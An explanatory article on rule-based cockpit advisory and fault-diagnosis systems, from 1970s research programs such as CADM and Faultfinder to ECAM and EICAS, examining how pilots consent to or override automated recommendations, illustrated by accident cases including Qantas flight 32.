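# Rule-based advisory systems in aircraft cockpits and the role of pilot consent

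## What a cockpit advisory system does and who commands the aircraft

A cockpit advisory system is onboard equipment that interprets flight data to inform the crew of what is happening or advise them on what to do. Some are simple, such as a bell that rings when an engine catches fire. Others, which engineers began building as research programs in the 1970s, use instrument readings to diagnose a problem and recommend a remedy. A few can also carry out the remedy. A human commands the aircraft in every case, so designers must decide when the system needs the pilot's agreement.

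*Artificial Intelligence and Human Error Prevention* (Chien, Brew and colleagues, 1980), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), works through a typical case. A three-engined airliner has just taken off. The crew has raised the landing gear, pulled the throttles back to climb power and retracted the flaps and slats, the surfaces that extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed. An onboard program compares the aircraft's speed and climb rate with the values expected for this configuration and finds both too low. Low thrust or high drag could explain this, so the program checks the engines, flaps, slats and gear. It finds that a bleed valve, which lets compressed air out of the engine, has failed on engine one. A flap has also stuck open, and the flap sensor has failed.

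The program then recommends shutting down engine one because its bad valve makes it burn too much fuel for the thrust it gives, and two good engines remain. It also reminds the crew of the speed limit that protects an extended flap and calculates throttle and elevator settings for a slower climb.

The pilot must now decide whether to check the gauges for engine one, comply, throttle back and wait, or refuse. Shutting down an engine in the climb is a serious step, and the pilot has not followed the chain of inference behind the recommendation. The program can only notify and recommend, because Chien and colleagues designed it as a "passive crew member". They ran the case as a computer demonstration, with a simulator supplying the data and an experimenter at a keyboard playing the crew. The demonstration is good evidence of what the designers had in mind, but not of how a real crew would respond.

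### Monitor, infer, advise, act

This example has four steps. The system monitors the aircraft by comparing sensor readings with expected values, and here it detects a sluggish climb. It infers a cause from that mismatch, then advises the crew of the cause and a remedy. The final step is to act by moving a control, which only the pilot does in this design.

Equipment differs in how many of these steps it covers. A fire bell monitors one quantity and sounds with almost no inference. *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations* (Chien, Davis and colleagues, 1975) describes CADM, a program for the US Air Force that covered all four. It ran on a simulated twin-jet fighter with 20 sensor readings and 12 pump and valve settings. When it detected a failure, it reset the pumps and valves itself, then monitored whether the correction had worked.

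A system that requires the pilot's consent usually requests it after recommending an action and before carrying it out. By then the system has finished its monitoring and inference. An error caused by a dead sensor or a badly written rule therefore reaches the pilot in a recommendation that looks much like a sound one. The pilot, who took no part in those earlier steps, has to notice the error, often in seconds.

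### Rules and where they come from

Most of the early reasoning programs were expert systems: programs that reach conclusions by applying a specialist's knowledge to the facts of a case. That knowledge usually takes the form of production rules, statements that if certain conditions hold, then some conclusion follows. CADM's test for a flame-out, the loss of combustion in an engine, has this form. Put into English, it reads roughly:

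If an engine's vibration and temperature are both in the flame-out range, and the program is not already dealing with a fire in that engine, the program adds a flame-out to the list of errors.

The third condition is needed because the response to an engine fire is to cut off the fuel, which cools the engine. Without this condition, the program would classify the cooling caused by its own remedy as a new failure. Much of the skill in writing rules is in handling exceptions like this one.

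The knowledge base is the stored collection of rules and facts. Separate software applies the rules, so engineers can add or correct a rule without rewriting the rest. The famous early systems were fairly small. Chien and colleagues report that DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, had about 100 rules, and that MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections, had over 300.

Software can run such rules in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from known facts and draws conclusions from them. If the boost pump has failed, for example, it concludes that the engine will lose fuel and that the engine's generator will therefore stop. In backward chaining, it starts from a hypothesis and looks for the facts that would have to be true if it were correct. Suppose the gauges suggest that engine one has flamed out. If it has, the generator, oil and hydraulic readings that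 depend on that engine should also be abnormal. If they are normal, a faulty instrument is the more likely cause.

In *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a literature review for the US Air Force, Martin (1986) expected both designers and pilots to prefer backward chaining. A backward-chaining system can show at any moment which hypothesis it is testing and why, whereas forward chaining can appear to move aimlessly between solutions. Martin thought pilots were unlikely to accept an expert system that could not explain its reasoning, but based this forecast on other fields, chiefly medicine, rather than on evidence about pilots.

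Engineers build a system that learns from data by giving a training procedure many recorded examples, such as engine readings paired with the fault that mechanics later found. The procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs match the examples. With a rule-based system, someone instead has to write down what counts as a flame-out, and this work is slow. Martin estimated that drawing out the chemists' knowledge for DENDRAL took approximately 15 person-years. But an engineer can read a rule, dispute it and trace a bad recommendation back to it, which is much harder with a large set of learned numbers.

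Written rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated, and Chien and colleagues conceded that no stored library of flight situations could include every fault and combination of faults. Rules taken from experts also don't guarantee expert performance. On 43 published medical cases that Martin cites, the diagnostic program INTERNIST was right 25 times, the treating physicians 28 times and the specialists who wrote the cases up 35 times. Advice of that quality is useful, but someone must still be able to reject it.

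### The commander's authority

Under United States regulations, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as ..." the operation of the aircraft (14 CFR 91.3, eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the code to the extent the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report only if it asks for one.

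The international counterpart is *Rules of the Air* (2024), which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes as the second annex to its founding convention. It also gives the pilot in command final authority and makes that pilot responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". On a plain reading, that covers flight on autopilot as well as flight by the copilot. The pilot in command may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

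Under one clause of the annex, nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of responsibility for taking the action that will best avert a collision, including a manoeuvre based on a resolution advisory. A resolution advisory is a collision avoidance system's instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

Both texts establish who is responsible for the flight, but neither requires equipment to get the pilot's consent before it acts. A pilot can be the final authority over an aircraft whose equipment has just moved a control unprompted, at least if the pilot can undo the movement. Rule-based advice can also conflict with the emergency provisions. Chien and colleagues wanted FAA regulations in their monitor's knowledge base, and a program that holds the regulations as rules could well advise against a deviation that the law permits in an emergency.

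### Four forms of consent

Designers have filled this gap in four main ways.

| Form of consent | When the pilot agrees | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for each action (management by consent) | Immediately before the action | The system proposes closing a fuel valve and waits for the pilot to press "accept". |
| Standing consent | Earlier, for a defined action in defined conditions | The crew arms the spoilers during the approach, and the panels rise from the wing at touchdown. |
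| Assumed unless refused (management by exception) | By letting the chance to object pass | A message announces a change of radio frequency in ten seconds, and the change goes ahead unless the pilot cancels it. |
| No prior consent, but a right to override | Not at all; the pilot can only stop or overpower the action | Close to a stall, a device pushes the control column forward, and the pilot can pull against it. |

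Standing consent and a mere right to override can look identical when the system acts, since a control moves without anyone pressing anything. The difference is that under standing consent, the pilot chose beforehand to arm the function. Under management by exception, a pilot's silence may mean that the pilot agrees or never saw the message.

Real designs mix these forms. CADM made most of its corrections without asking the pilot. It asked for approval only when every workable remedy involved a conflict and the one being considered needed a control that the pilot had changed within the last minute. If the pilot refused, CADM looked for another remedy. If the pilot's settings blocked every remedy, it reported a conflict and left the failure uncorrected.

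Chien and colleagues explained that the program seldom consulted the pilot because discussing every minor issue might create more work for the pilot than having no program at all. In the same 1975 report, they held that the pilot should have control over the results at all times, but also observed that CADM might correct a failure before the pilot became aware of it. Those two positions are hard to reconcile. A display listed each failure and the state of its correction, but the program was meant to help pilots who had no time to look at it.

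Airline flying has since moved somewhat towards assuming the pilot's consent unless the pilot refuses. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, described pilots as increasingly evaluating a solution that the automation has computed, then either stopping it or letting it continue. He drew on a survey of 273 pilots at one major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. Pilots mentioned trust in the automation in roughly 16 percent of the 105 written answers on the subject, and several said they deliberately distrusted it to keep themselves watching. These are pilots' own accounts of their habits, so they don't show how often the watching catches anything.

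### Why designers wanted such aids

The most obvious reason was the number of warnings. *Aircraft Alerting Systems Criteria Study* (Veitengruber, Boucek and Smith, 1977) counted the alerts on commercial jets for the FAA. The number of warnings had nearly doubled from narrow-body to wide-body aircraft, and the number of less urgent cautions and advisories had grown substantially with each new design. Larger aircraft, new regulations, more complex systems and differing philosophies among airlines and manufacturers all contributed. Most of the added warnings, though, were red flags for new ways that more complex autopilots and avionics could fail. Much of the alerting problem that new automation was supposed to relieve had therefore come from earlier automation.

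A single fault can also set off many alerts. In an example from Chien and colleagues, the boost pump for engine one fails. The engine loses fuel and stops, its generator and hydraulic system fail, and the load on the other generators rises. The crew has to trace these simultaneous symptoms back to the pump, possibly while relying on a faulty instrument. Flight crews at a United Airlines training centre told the group that they were close to the limit of how many warning signals they could respond to, and that they sometimes doubted the signals. The pilots the group interviewed wanted a computer to share the monitoring, check instrument readings against one another and propose recovery procedures. The developers conducted these interviews themselves and spoke to only eight people, six of them senior captains at one airline, so the interviews show little more than that some pilots were interested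 in the idea.

Crews were also shrinking. Many jets carried a flight engineer, whose job included diagnosing faults in the aircraft's systems, and the diagnosis program in the bleed-valve case was modeled on that job. A dispute over whether new airliners needed a third crew member led President Reagan to appoint a task force. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80 and potentially the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

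The dispute was partly about automation. Advocates of three-member crews, led by the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the workload. Manufacturers and airlines answered that the systems were proven, and that a third crew member with too little to do would be bored and distract the others. The task force could cite a strong safety record. In 1980, two-crew aircraft made about 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures, and certified-route carriers had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger operations. But McLucas and colleagues were careful not to claim that smaller crews had caused the improvement in accident rates.

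Martin described the problem in combat aircraft, where one person may have to do everything, as information overload. Each new sensor and display had added something for the pilot to read.

The main early dates are these:

- **1964:** The Boeing 727 enters airline service. Its pilots compute almost every performance and navigation solution themselves.
- **February 1975:** The University of Illinois group demonstrates CADM.
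- **Late 1977:** The same laboratory begins SECURE, the project behind the bleed-valve case.
- **1979:** The FAA starts a study of alerting guidelines, which grows to include a computer that would monitor the safety of the flight as a whole.
- **July 1981:** The presidential task force endorses two-pilot crews.
- **1984–85:** Two major airlines test TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that issues resolution advisories, in limited service, as the Flight Safety Foundation (1993) recounted.
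- **1986:** Martin's review describes the Pilot's Associate, a military programme to give combat pilots expert advice on tactics, mission plans and the state of the aircraft.

Expert systems in every field were still mostly experimental in the mid-1980s. Martin tabulated the 179 systems in a 1985 catalogue, and only nine were commercially available.

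## How rules turn flight data into a diagnosis

In the 1980s, the flight control computers of a research aircraft output their status as single bits, each indicating, for example, whether a gyro had failed or a mode was on. In *Description of an Experimental Expert System Flight Status Monitor*, Duke and Regenie (1985) of NASA's Dryden Flight Research Facility described as typical a control system with 66 failure bits and 30 status bits, sampled 40 times a second, for a total of 3,840 readings a second. They thought this could be at or beyond the limit of what a person can process. The readings mattered because many advanced aircraft were too unstable to control without the computers.

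Duke and Regenie's program turns the bits into a short account of what has failed and what to do. It was an offline prototype that took its input from recorded flights, simulation files or a user who set the bits at a terminal. NASA planned to connect a real-time version to a piloted simulator, then put it in the control room to help engineers on the ground, and link it to the test pilot only in the last phase. Duke and Regenie explain how such inference works but report no test of how often the program was right.

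### From bits to conclusions

The control system has three channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and the channels vote on the commands sent to the control surfaces. The system also has a backup of a different design. Because of this redundancy, losing one gyro is a minor problem but losing three is a serious one, so the program has to count failures as well as detect them.

Indicator rules give each bit a name. When a bit is on, the program adds a fact such as "pitch-rate gyro A has failed" to a common store. Other rules group similar indicators and add the number of failures in the group. Ordinary if-then production rules describe what depends on what, and Duke and Regenie give two samples, which run roughly as follows:

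- If the pitch-rate gyros have failed, the longitudinal rate-damping mode has failed too.
- If the primary flight control system and its backup have both failed, the procedure is ejection.

Pitch-rate gyros measure how fast the nose is rising or falling, and the damping mode uses that signal to steady the motion.

The forward-chaining software goes through the list of rules repeatedly. On each pass, it applies the rules whose conditions match the facts in the store and adds their conclusions to the store. A new fact may satisfy a rule that did not match before, so the software continues until a pass applies no rules.

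Suppose the failure bits for all three pitch-rate gyros come on. The sample rules also need a linking rule, which an engineer might write as "if three pitch-rate gyros have failed, the gyros as a group have failed". Suppose too that the rules are listed in an awkward order, with the gyro rule first, the ejection rule second and the linking rule last.

| Step | What the software finds | Fact it adds |
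|---|---|---|
| Reading the bits | Three failure bits are on | Gyro A has failed; gyro B has failed; gyro C has failed |
| Counting | The three bits belong to one group | Three pitch-rate gyros have failed |
| Pass 1 | Only the linking rule matches | The pitch-rate gyros as a group have failed |
| Pass 2 | The gyro rule now matches | The longitudinal rate-damping mode has failed |
| Pass 3 | No rule has anything to add | None, so the software stops |

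The gyro rule was at the top of the list but could not fire until pass 2, because the fact it needed did not exist until the end of pass 1. Repeated passes let engineers write rules separately without working out how they link up. The ejection rule never fires here because the store contains no record of either control system failing.

If later data indicate that both systems have failed, that rule fires at once, even if both reports are false, because the software has no evidence beyond the bits. Duke and Regenie therefore added rules that compare the aircraft's own failure reports with what the program has deduced, and compare the three channels with one another. When a comparison reveals a conflict, further rules try to isolate the fault and may ask the user for information. The program can also detect failures that the aircraft's own failure logic misses. Duke and Regenie saw this as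 a cheap way to work around design flaws that would cost too much to correct in the vehicle.

### What the aircraft can still do

An engineer who learns that the damping mode has failed will want to know whether the flight can continue. The program checks this by chaining backward. The user lists hypotheses about the aircraft's remaining abilities, best first, and the software takes each in turn and looks for the facts that hypothesis requires. In the gyro case, the first hypothesis might be "every control mode works". That requires the damping mode, which the store lists as failed, so the software drops the hypothesis and tries a weaker one, such as "the primary system can control the aircraft without pitch damping". The first hypothesis that holds gives the highest level at which the system still operates.

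The same ordered list supports what Duke and Regenie call next worst failure analysis, which identifies the worst consequence of any one further failure. Suppose the backup system has failed but the primary still works. The aircraft flies as before, and a panel of lights would show one fault among nearly a hundred indicators. But if the primary system also fails, both conditions of the ejection rule are met. A crew that learns this early can end the test and land.

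While the program pauses between samples, the user can also see which indicators are on, which rules it has used and which facts it has deduced, and can ask for the reasons behind any deduction. The program rebuilds these reasons from its stored facts, the input and the rules. In the gyro case, it would trace the damping mode back to the group of gyros, then to the count, then to the three bits. The user can set the program to explain certain conclusions automatically, such as those that signal an emergency.

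Someone reviewing a recorded flight can pause it to read an explanation. The plan for the cockpit version included sending explanations up to the pilot along with the warnings, but a pilot in an unstable aircraft with a failing control system has little time to read a chain of deductions, and an explanation can't inform the pilot's consent if it arrives too late to read.

Duke and Regenie placed their program on a scale of five levels of monitoring automation:

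| Level | What the equipment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displays raw indicators | Early flights of the HiMAT research aircraft, where an engineer watched over 100 lights |
| 2 | Applies some logic, but leaves the engineer to work out the state of the system | The AFTI/F-16 and X-29 research aircraft |
| 3 | Interprets the data and reports the state of the system | The Dryden monitor |
| 4 | Also recommends corrective action and gives reasons | The planned extension of the Dryden monitor |
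| 5 | Evaluates the system and reconfigures it automatically | None given |

At level 4 a person carries out the remedy, and at level 5 the equipment does. Management by consent, in which the equipment proposes a reconfiguration and waits for approval, falls between the two, and the scale has no level for it.

*A knowledge-based flight status monitor for real-time application in digital avionics systems* describes a later version of the monitor for the mission control room. This version uses fault indicators that the aircraft radios to the ground. *An American knowledge base in England* describes how engineers rebuilt the monitor's knowledge base in MUSE, a British software toolkit, under an agreement between Dryden and Britain's Royal Aerospace Establishment.

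### When the right value keeps changing

The Dryden program received bits that the aircraft's failure logic had already set. SECURE (Safety Enhancement by Computer Reasoning), the University of Illinois project behind the bleed-valve case, had to start from readings such as speed and climb rate and determine which were wrong. As a passive crew member, SECURE could only advise, and its advice depended on identifying those readings correctly.

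Some readings can be checked against a fixed limit. In an example from Chien and colleagues, engine temperature should stay below 800 degrees Celsius. The correct climb speed, however, depends on the situation. A three-engined jet normally climbs at ten knots above a reference speed called V2. If an engine fails just after lift-off, the crew should climb at V2, then level off at 1,000 feet to gain speed and retract the flaps. A monitor that stored only the normal profile would wrongly flag this response as an error.

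The group's early monitor held a library of flight phases, each with its own expected values. Any such library has gaps, and the monitor could also apply the wrong entry when an unusual situation resembled a stored one. Chien and colleagues therefore began work on a replacement that derives the expected values from knowledge on four levels: the goals of the flight phase, the forces on the aircraft, the control settings that produce those forces, and the engine, fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems that support the controls.

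The program can reason down these levels, as it did in the bleed-valve case, from a weak climb to particular parts. It can also reason up them. An overheating engine means a shutdown, which means less speed and a slower climb. The program then consults a ranked list of what to preserve in the climb phase, which begins with engine thrust, then not losing height, then keeping at least 200 knots.

When the monitor suspects low thrust, it calls a separate diagnosis program, which proceeds in four steps:

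1. It lists the stored failures that could affect the engine: flame-out, a failed bleed valve, faulty fuel control and fuel starvation.
2. It checks the equipment that the engine drives, to rule out a faulty instrument.
3. If the engine really is weak, it works back through whatever feeds the engine, from the fuel system to the electrical supply for the pumps.
4. If everything upstream is sound, it concludes that the fault lies in the engine and matches the readings against stored patterns. A failed bleed valve, for instance, gives low shaft speeds, a high exhaust temperature and a low engine pressure ratio, a measure of thrust.

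Several causes may still fit the flight data after the rules have been applied. Chien and colleagues proposed that the program could then suggest an experiment, such as cutting the throttle by half and watching the response. In a passive design, only the pilot can do this. The pilot would have to agree to disturb an engine that may be failing to find out whether it is, which seems harder to judge than a request to fix a known fault.

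By 1980 the group had put most of its effort into the upper two levels and had built only parts of the others. The program could demonstrate a limited number of scenarios.

### Faultfinder: rules backed by a model

Faultfinder, a program from NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, was tested more than either of these. It covered the engines and hydraulics of a generic airliner. *An evaluation of a real-time fault diagnosis expert system for aircraft applications* (Schutte, Abbott and colleagues, 1987) explains that diagnosis in flight is hard because failures spread while the aircraft keeps flying, the crew compensates for them, and the available information is incomplete.

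Abbott's *Fault Diagnosis* describes the design as a chain of modules. MONITAUR monitors the sensors and produces symptoms, DRAPhyS turns the symptoms into a diagnosis, and a planned module called RECORS would work out a response for the crew.

MONITAUR runs a numerical simulation of a healthy engine under the same conditions as the real one, and reports a symptom whenever a reading differs from the simulated value by more than sensor noise would explain. Cockpit alerts of the time generally triggered only when a reading crossed a fixed limit, so MONITAUR can report trouble earlier. It can also record the order in which readings went wrong, which is important for diagnosis.

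*Robust Fault Diagnosis of Physical Systems in Operation* (Abbott, 1991) describes the two stages of DRAPhyS (Diagnostic Reasoning About Physical Systems). The first stage is a set of rules drawn from pilots, engine designers and past cases. For example, the rule for a foreign object in the engine requires that the pressure ratio, exhaust temperature and fuel flow fluctuate together, and that the pressure ratio and exhaust temperature then fall.

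Stage 2 handles faults that no rule describes. It uses a model of about 40 components and 100 connections between them, and checks only whether a reading is abnormal, not whether it is high or low. Some connections are functional; for example, the compressor depends on air from the fan. Others represent physical closeness, because a broken fan blade can cut a hydraulic line that has no functional link to the fan.

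Abbott (1988), in *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space*, describes how a program diagnoses a failing engine fan. The first abnormal reading is the fan's shaft speed. The program considers each engine component as the possible source, simulates how the fault would spread, and keeps the explanations that fit the symptoms so far. This leaves two possibilities, that the fan has failed or that its speed sensor has. A moment later the compressor's shaft speed also becomes abnormal. A broken fan sensor could not affect the compressor, so only the fan failure remains. If hydraulic pressure then drops too, the program infers that the fan has physically damaged the nearby hydraulic line, so a single fault still explains all the symptoms.

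However, stage 2 gives a less specific answer, since it can name the fan but not what broke in it. In Abbott's interviews, pilots said they had default actions for this situation. A pilot who knew only that the fan had failed would shut down the engine, whereas one who knew that ice was the cause would turn on the de-icing system. So a vague diagnosis can still support a decision, but it may lead a pilot to shut down an engine that a more exact diagnosis would have saved.

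### The test on eight accidents

Abbott tested DRAPhyS on eight engine failures that the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated. Four had guided the design, and she set the other four aside until the prototype was complete. A colleague who did not know how the diagnosis worked read the investigation reports and wrote the symptoms as MONITAUR would have produced them. Both stages ran on every case.

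| Flight | What happened | Stage 1: rules | Stage 2: model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United 611, 1970 | Turbine blade failed | Turbine blade separation; flame-out | Fan, compressor, combustor or turbine |
| National 27, 1973 | Fan broke up | Turbine blade separation | Fan |
| Overseas National 32, 1975 | Engine took in many gulls | No diagnosis | Fan, compressor, combustor or turbine |
| Southern 242, 1977 | Both engines took in massive amounts of water | Turbine blade separation; flame-out | Combustor, turbine or a sensor |
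| American 191, 1979 | Engine tore off the wing | Fuel system failure; flame-out | Fan, with damage to hydraulics |
| Northwest 79, 1981 | Fan blade failed | Turbine blade separation | Fan |
| Air Florida 2198, 1981 | Turbine disk burst | Turbine blade separation | Combustor, turbine or a sensor |
| Eastern 935, 1981 | Bearing failed | Turbine blade separation; flame-out | Compressor |

A diagnosis counted as a success if the right cause was among those listed. Abbott reported success in seven of the eight cases. The model succeeded in all seven and the rules in only two, the United and Air Florida accidents. The program failed on Southern 242 because the model could not treat something entering the engine as the source of a fault. Each diagnosis took less than ten seconds, and the program never listed more than six valid explanations.

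The score of seven out of eight overstates how well the model did. In two of the successes it listed all four main sections of the engine, so its diagnosis showed little more than which engine was in trouble. That might have been enough for United 611. The captain thought both engines were failing, abandoned the take-off and ran past the end of the runway, although one engine worked throughout. American 191 counted as a success because the model identified the fan as the source and traced the damage from there to the hydraulics, but the whole engine had come off the wing. Abbott wrote that this case involved several simultaneous failures and did not truly test a program built for single ones. The score also includes four cases that had shaped the program's design.

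The rules did much worse. Stage 1 proposed turbine blade separation in six of the eight cases and was wrong in four of them. The rule for that fault needed only a few symptoms, and stage 1 did not require an explanation to cover all the symptoms present. A pilot who saw only the stage 1 output would have received a specific, plausible but false diagnosis in half of these emergencies.

The reports mostly recorded what the crew had noticed, often after several gauges had gone wrong, so the reconstructed symptoms lacked the order of events. As a result, the model could not narrow down the United and Overseas National cases. The reconstruction also helped the program, because symptoms written out by a colleague contain none of the false ones that a live monitor produces.

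False symptoms were a serious problem when Boeing engineers ran MONITAUR on real engine data. Shontz, Records and Antonelli (1992), in *Flight Deck Engine Advisor*, greatly reduced the false symptoms but could not eliminate them, and considered it imperative to solve the problem before taking the diagnosis much further. Of the sources they tried, only Boeing's propulsion groups could supply recordings of real faults together with matching data from a healthy engine. Abbott had been able to test the reasoning fairly using accident reports, but the Boeing work suggests that the monitor supplying the symptoms was the weaker part of the system.

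### Getting the diagnosis across

A correct diagnosis is useless if the crew misreads it. Palmer (1989), in *Display Interface Concepts for Automated Fault Diagnosis*, tested several displays for Faultfinder's output on twelve people at Langley. Seven were licensed pilots, whose flying experience ranged from 95 to more than 8,000 hours. Each subject saw a display briefly, then answered written questions about it from memory.

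One experiment displayed the current state of two engines for one second, as either pictographs (small drawings of the engine parts) or labelled block diagrams. The other displayed for five seconds how a fault had spread, as a series of pictographs, a series of block diagrams or a text list with times.

| What the display showed | Pictographs | Block diagrams | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state, seen for one second | 80.0% | 88.1% | Not tested |
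| History of the fault, seen for five seconds | 79.5% | 66.7% | 56.4% |

The difference for current state was not statistically significant. For fault history, subjects did significantly better with pictographs than with block diagrams or text. All twelve subjects preferred pictographs for current state, even though they scored slightly better with blocks. Palmer concluded that pictographs were easier to understand for both kinds of information, but his experiment on current state does not support this. He suspected that the subjects had memorised the pattern of coloured blocks and worked out its meaning afterwards.

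Text did better in another Langley study, where pilots identified faulty systems faster with either pictures or text, according to Abbott. That study measured response time and concerned the state of the systems, so it does not contradict Palmer's result on fault history. People also left things out when a fault involved several subsystems, which is when a diagnostic aid would be most useful.

In Palmer's tests, the diagnoses came from prepared files, and the questions covered only what the display had shown. A subject could answer every question correctly without considering whether the diagnosis was right. Consent depends on that judgement, which takes longer than five seconds of looking at a display.

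### Where the inference breaks

Sensors are a weak point because they can fail and because many measure something other than what the diagnosis needs. In Abbott's example, a fuel temperature sensor can read normally while the fuel line it sits on is faulty. Designers could add more sensors, and Chien and colleagues thought a computer could use many more than a pilot could watch, but each added sensor could also fail.

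Rules have particular trouble with faults that spread, because a rule that describes a sequence of symptoms fires only when the sequence is complete. Icing and a foreign object both start with fluctuating engine readings, but the foreign-object rule does not fire until the readings begin to fall. By then, the crew may have lost the chance to prevent damage. An engineer could write a separate rule for every stage of every fault, but the rule base would be much larger. The model in DRAPhyS avoids this by extending its existing explanations as new symptoms arrive.

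DRAPhyS could follow one fault into other systems but had no working method for diagnosing two independent faults at once. The Illinois group hoped to diagnose multiple failures, but conceded that a bad fuel control together with a bad bleed valve gave readings that were hard to tell apart with the usual engine gauges.

A pilot's normal response to a fault can disrupt the diagnosis. On Eastern 935, the speed of one engine's compressor shaft became abnormal. The pilot reduced the throttle and the reading returned to normal, but the engine later disintegrated. The stage 1 rules in DRAPhyS assume that the crew does nothing, and stage 2 assumes that a component, once abnormal, stays abnormal. A pilot who makes a symptom disappear violates both assumptions and may remove the evidence that a fault is still there. Intermittent faults have the same effect.

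A rule-based system can also miss a fault that its rules omit or describe too narrowly. DRAPhyS had a rule for foreign objects but produced no stage 1 diagnosis for Overseas National 32. The rule described a light ingestion, after which the engine keeps running, but the gulls destroyed this engine almost immediately. Abbott doubted that anyone could list every form such a fault might take. She also found pilots a poor source of rules because they rarely diagnose, and instead see certain symptoms and take certain actions. If she is right, a pilot asked to approve a diagnosis has to make a kind of judgement that pilots seldom practise.

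DRAPhyS could not rank its explanations by likelihood either. A bird in the engine is a much more likely explanation during take-off than at 30,000 feet, but the program would list it the same way in both cases. In an emergency, the pilot would have to judge which of up to six listed causes was most likely.

Adding rules covers more cases, but Duke and Regenie found that running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of production rules applied. They replaced many of those rules with simple lists and split the rest into smaller sets that the computer could process one after another. The rules also need consistent wording. If two rules describe the same condition in slightly different words, the software treats the descriptions as different conditions and a rule may fail to fire, which is one reason a large rule base is hard to verify. After what they called a "brief but painful experience"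 of entering rules directly, Duke and Regenie built a tool to keep the wording consistent.

Faultfinder's computers were also slow. When Shontz and colleagues ran MONITAUR on a desktop computer of the time, it could keep up with live data only if samples were several seconds apart. Faster hardware has since removed much of that difficulty, but a crew would still take longer to read a longer list of possible causes.

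Abbott included only the likely paths of physical damage in her model because including every possible path would have produced too many explanations and taken too long. When an engine fan broke up on National 27, fragments hit the engine on the other wing. The model had no path for damage from one wing's engine to the other's, so DRAPhyS would have treated any trouble in the second engine as a separate fault.

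## Alerts and instructions in aircraft now flying

The advisory systems that reached airline service do far less automated reasoning than Faultfinder did. Engineers decide before delivery which readings trigger each message and which procedure goes with it, and the onboard computer does not search for explanations in flight. Crew alerting systems work this way, reporting faults in the aircraft and listing what to do about them. Collision avoidance systems also follow fixed rules, but they give pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft, and pilots have only seconds to respond.

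### From a sensed fault to a checklist

Airbus calls its crew alerting system ECAM, for electronic centralised aircraft monitor. Boeing's equivalent is EICAS, the engine-indicating and crew-alerting system, which entered service in 1982 on the 767. Both replaced many of the separate lamps and gauges of earlier cockpits with messages on a shared screen.

Suppose an Airbus A320 is cruising when fluid leaks from one of its three hydraulic systems, the one Airbus calls green. The ECAM logic for this fault amounts to a single production rule:

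If the fluid level in the green reservoir is low and the current phase of flight does not suppress the message, the computer displays an amber message, sounds a chime and lists the procedure.

The procedure tells the crew to switch off the green system's pump and a unit that transfers power between hydraulic systems. A pilot moves the switches. The computer detects each new switch position and removes the matching instruction from the screen, so the crew can see what remains. It then lists the equipment the aircraft has lost and any effect on the landing.

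When several faults occur together, the software ranks the messages. Red warnings, which require immediate action, come before amber cautions, and the least urgent amber messages are silent. EICAS uses a similar ranking of warnings, cautions and advisories. Certification rules reserve red for warnings, so the colours are familiar to pilots who move between manufacturers.

The software also suppresses some messages. On the A320, ECAM suppresses most of them from about 80 knots on the take-off run until 1,500 feet, and again from 800 feet on the approach until the aircraft has slowed to 80 knots on the runway. A crew that abandons a take-off at high speed may run out of runway, as happened to United 611, and few faults justify that risk. The software also suppresses messages about the effects of the crew's own actions, such as falling oil pressure in an engine that a pilot has deliberately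 shut down. CADM's flame-out rule needed the same kind of exception.

ECAM makes one modest inference about causes. If a failure disables other equipment, the screen marks it as the primary failure and lists the affected systems separately. This would help in the case Chien and colleagues described, where a failed boost pump produced a string of symptoms. But engineers defined these links in advance, and the links follow the aircraft's normal plumbing and wiring.

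On early EICAS aircraft, the crew read the message and then looked up the procedure in a paper handbook. The Boeing 777 of 1995 put the checklists on a screen. A pilot opens the checklist for a message, the software ticks off the steps it can sense, such as setting a switch, and the crew ticks off the rest. If a step belongs later in the flight, the software moves it to the approach or landing checklist so that the crew does not have to remember it.

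All these systems leave the pilots to carry out the remedy, so the crew consents by performing each step. Airlines add a check between the two pilots for actions that are hard to reverse. For example, before cutting off fuel to an engine, one pilot touches the control and waits for the other to confirm that it is the right one. This guards against moving the wrong lever, but it does not test whether the message is correct.

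### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet out of Singapore when its No. 2 engine burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated. In *Uncontained Failure*, Lacagnina (2013) traces the accident to a badly machined oil pipe, which cracked and leaked. The oil caught fire and a turbine disc broke up. Pieces of the disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring.

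ECAM first displayed an overheat warning for the damaged engine, and many other messages soon followed. Press reports cited in Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* put the number at more than 50. Two of the three remaining engines were operating in a degraded mode. The green hydraulic system was low on pressure and fluid, and the other hydraulic system had pump faults at engine four.

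The crew held near Singapore and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages, but they did not carry out every procedure. Some messages about fuel imbalance called for moving fuel between tanks. The crew did not trust the damaged fuel system and left the fuel where it was. ECAM had detected the imbalance correctly, but its procedure was designed for intact tanks and pipes, and the crew had reason to think these were damaged.

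The aircraft was also about 50 tonnes over its maximum landing weight. The crew entered its condition into a landing-distance program, which returned no answer. The runway was dry, so they removed the wet-runway inputs, and the program then predicted that the aircraft would stop with about 100 metres to spare. In the summary of *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the ATSB found that the crew had completed the required actions for "the multitude of system failures" and returned safely.

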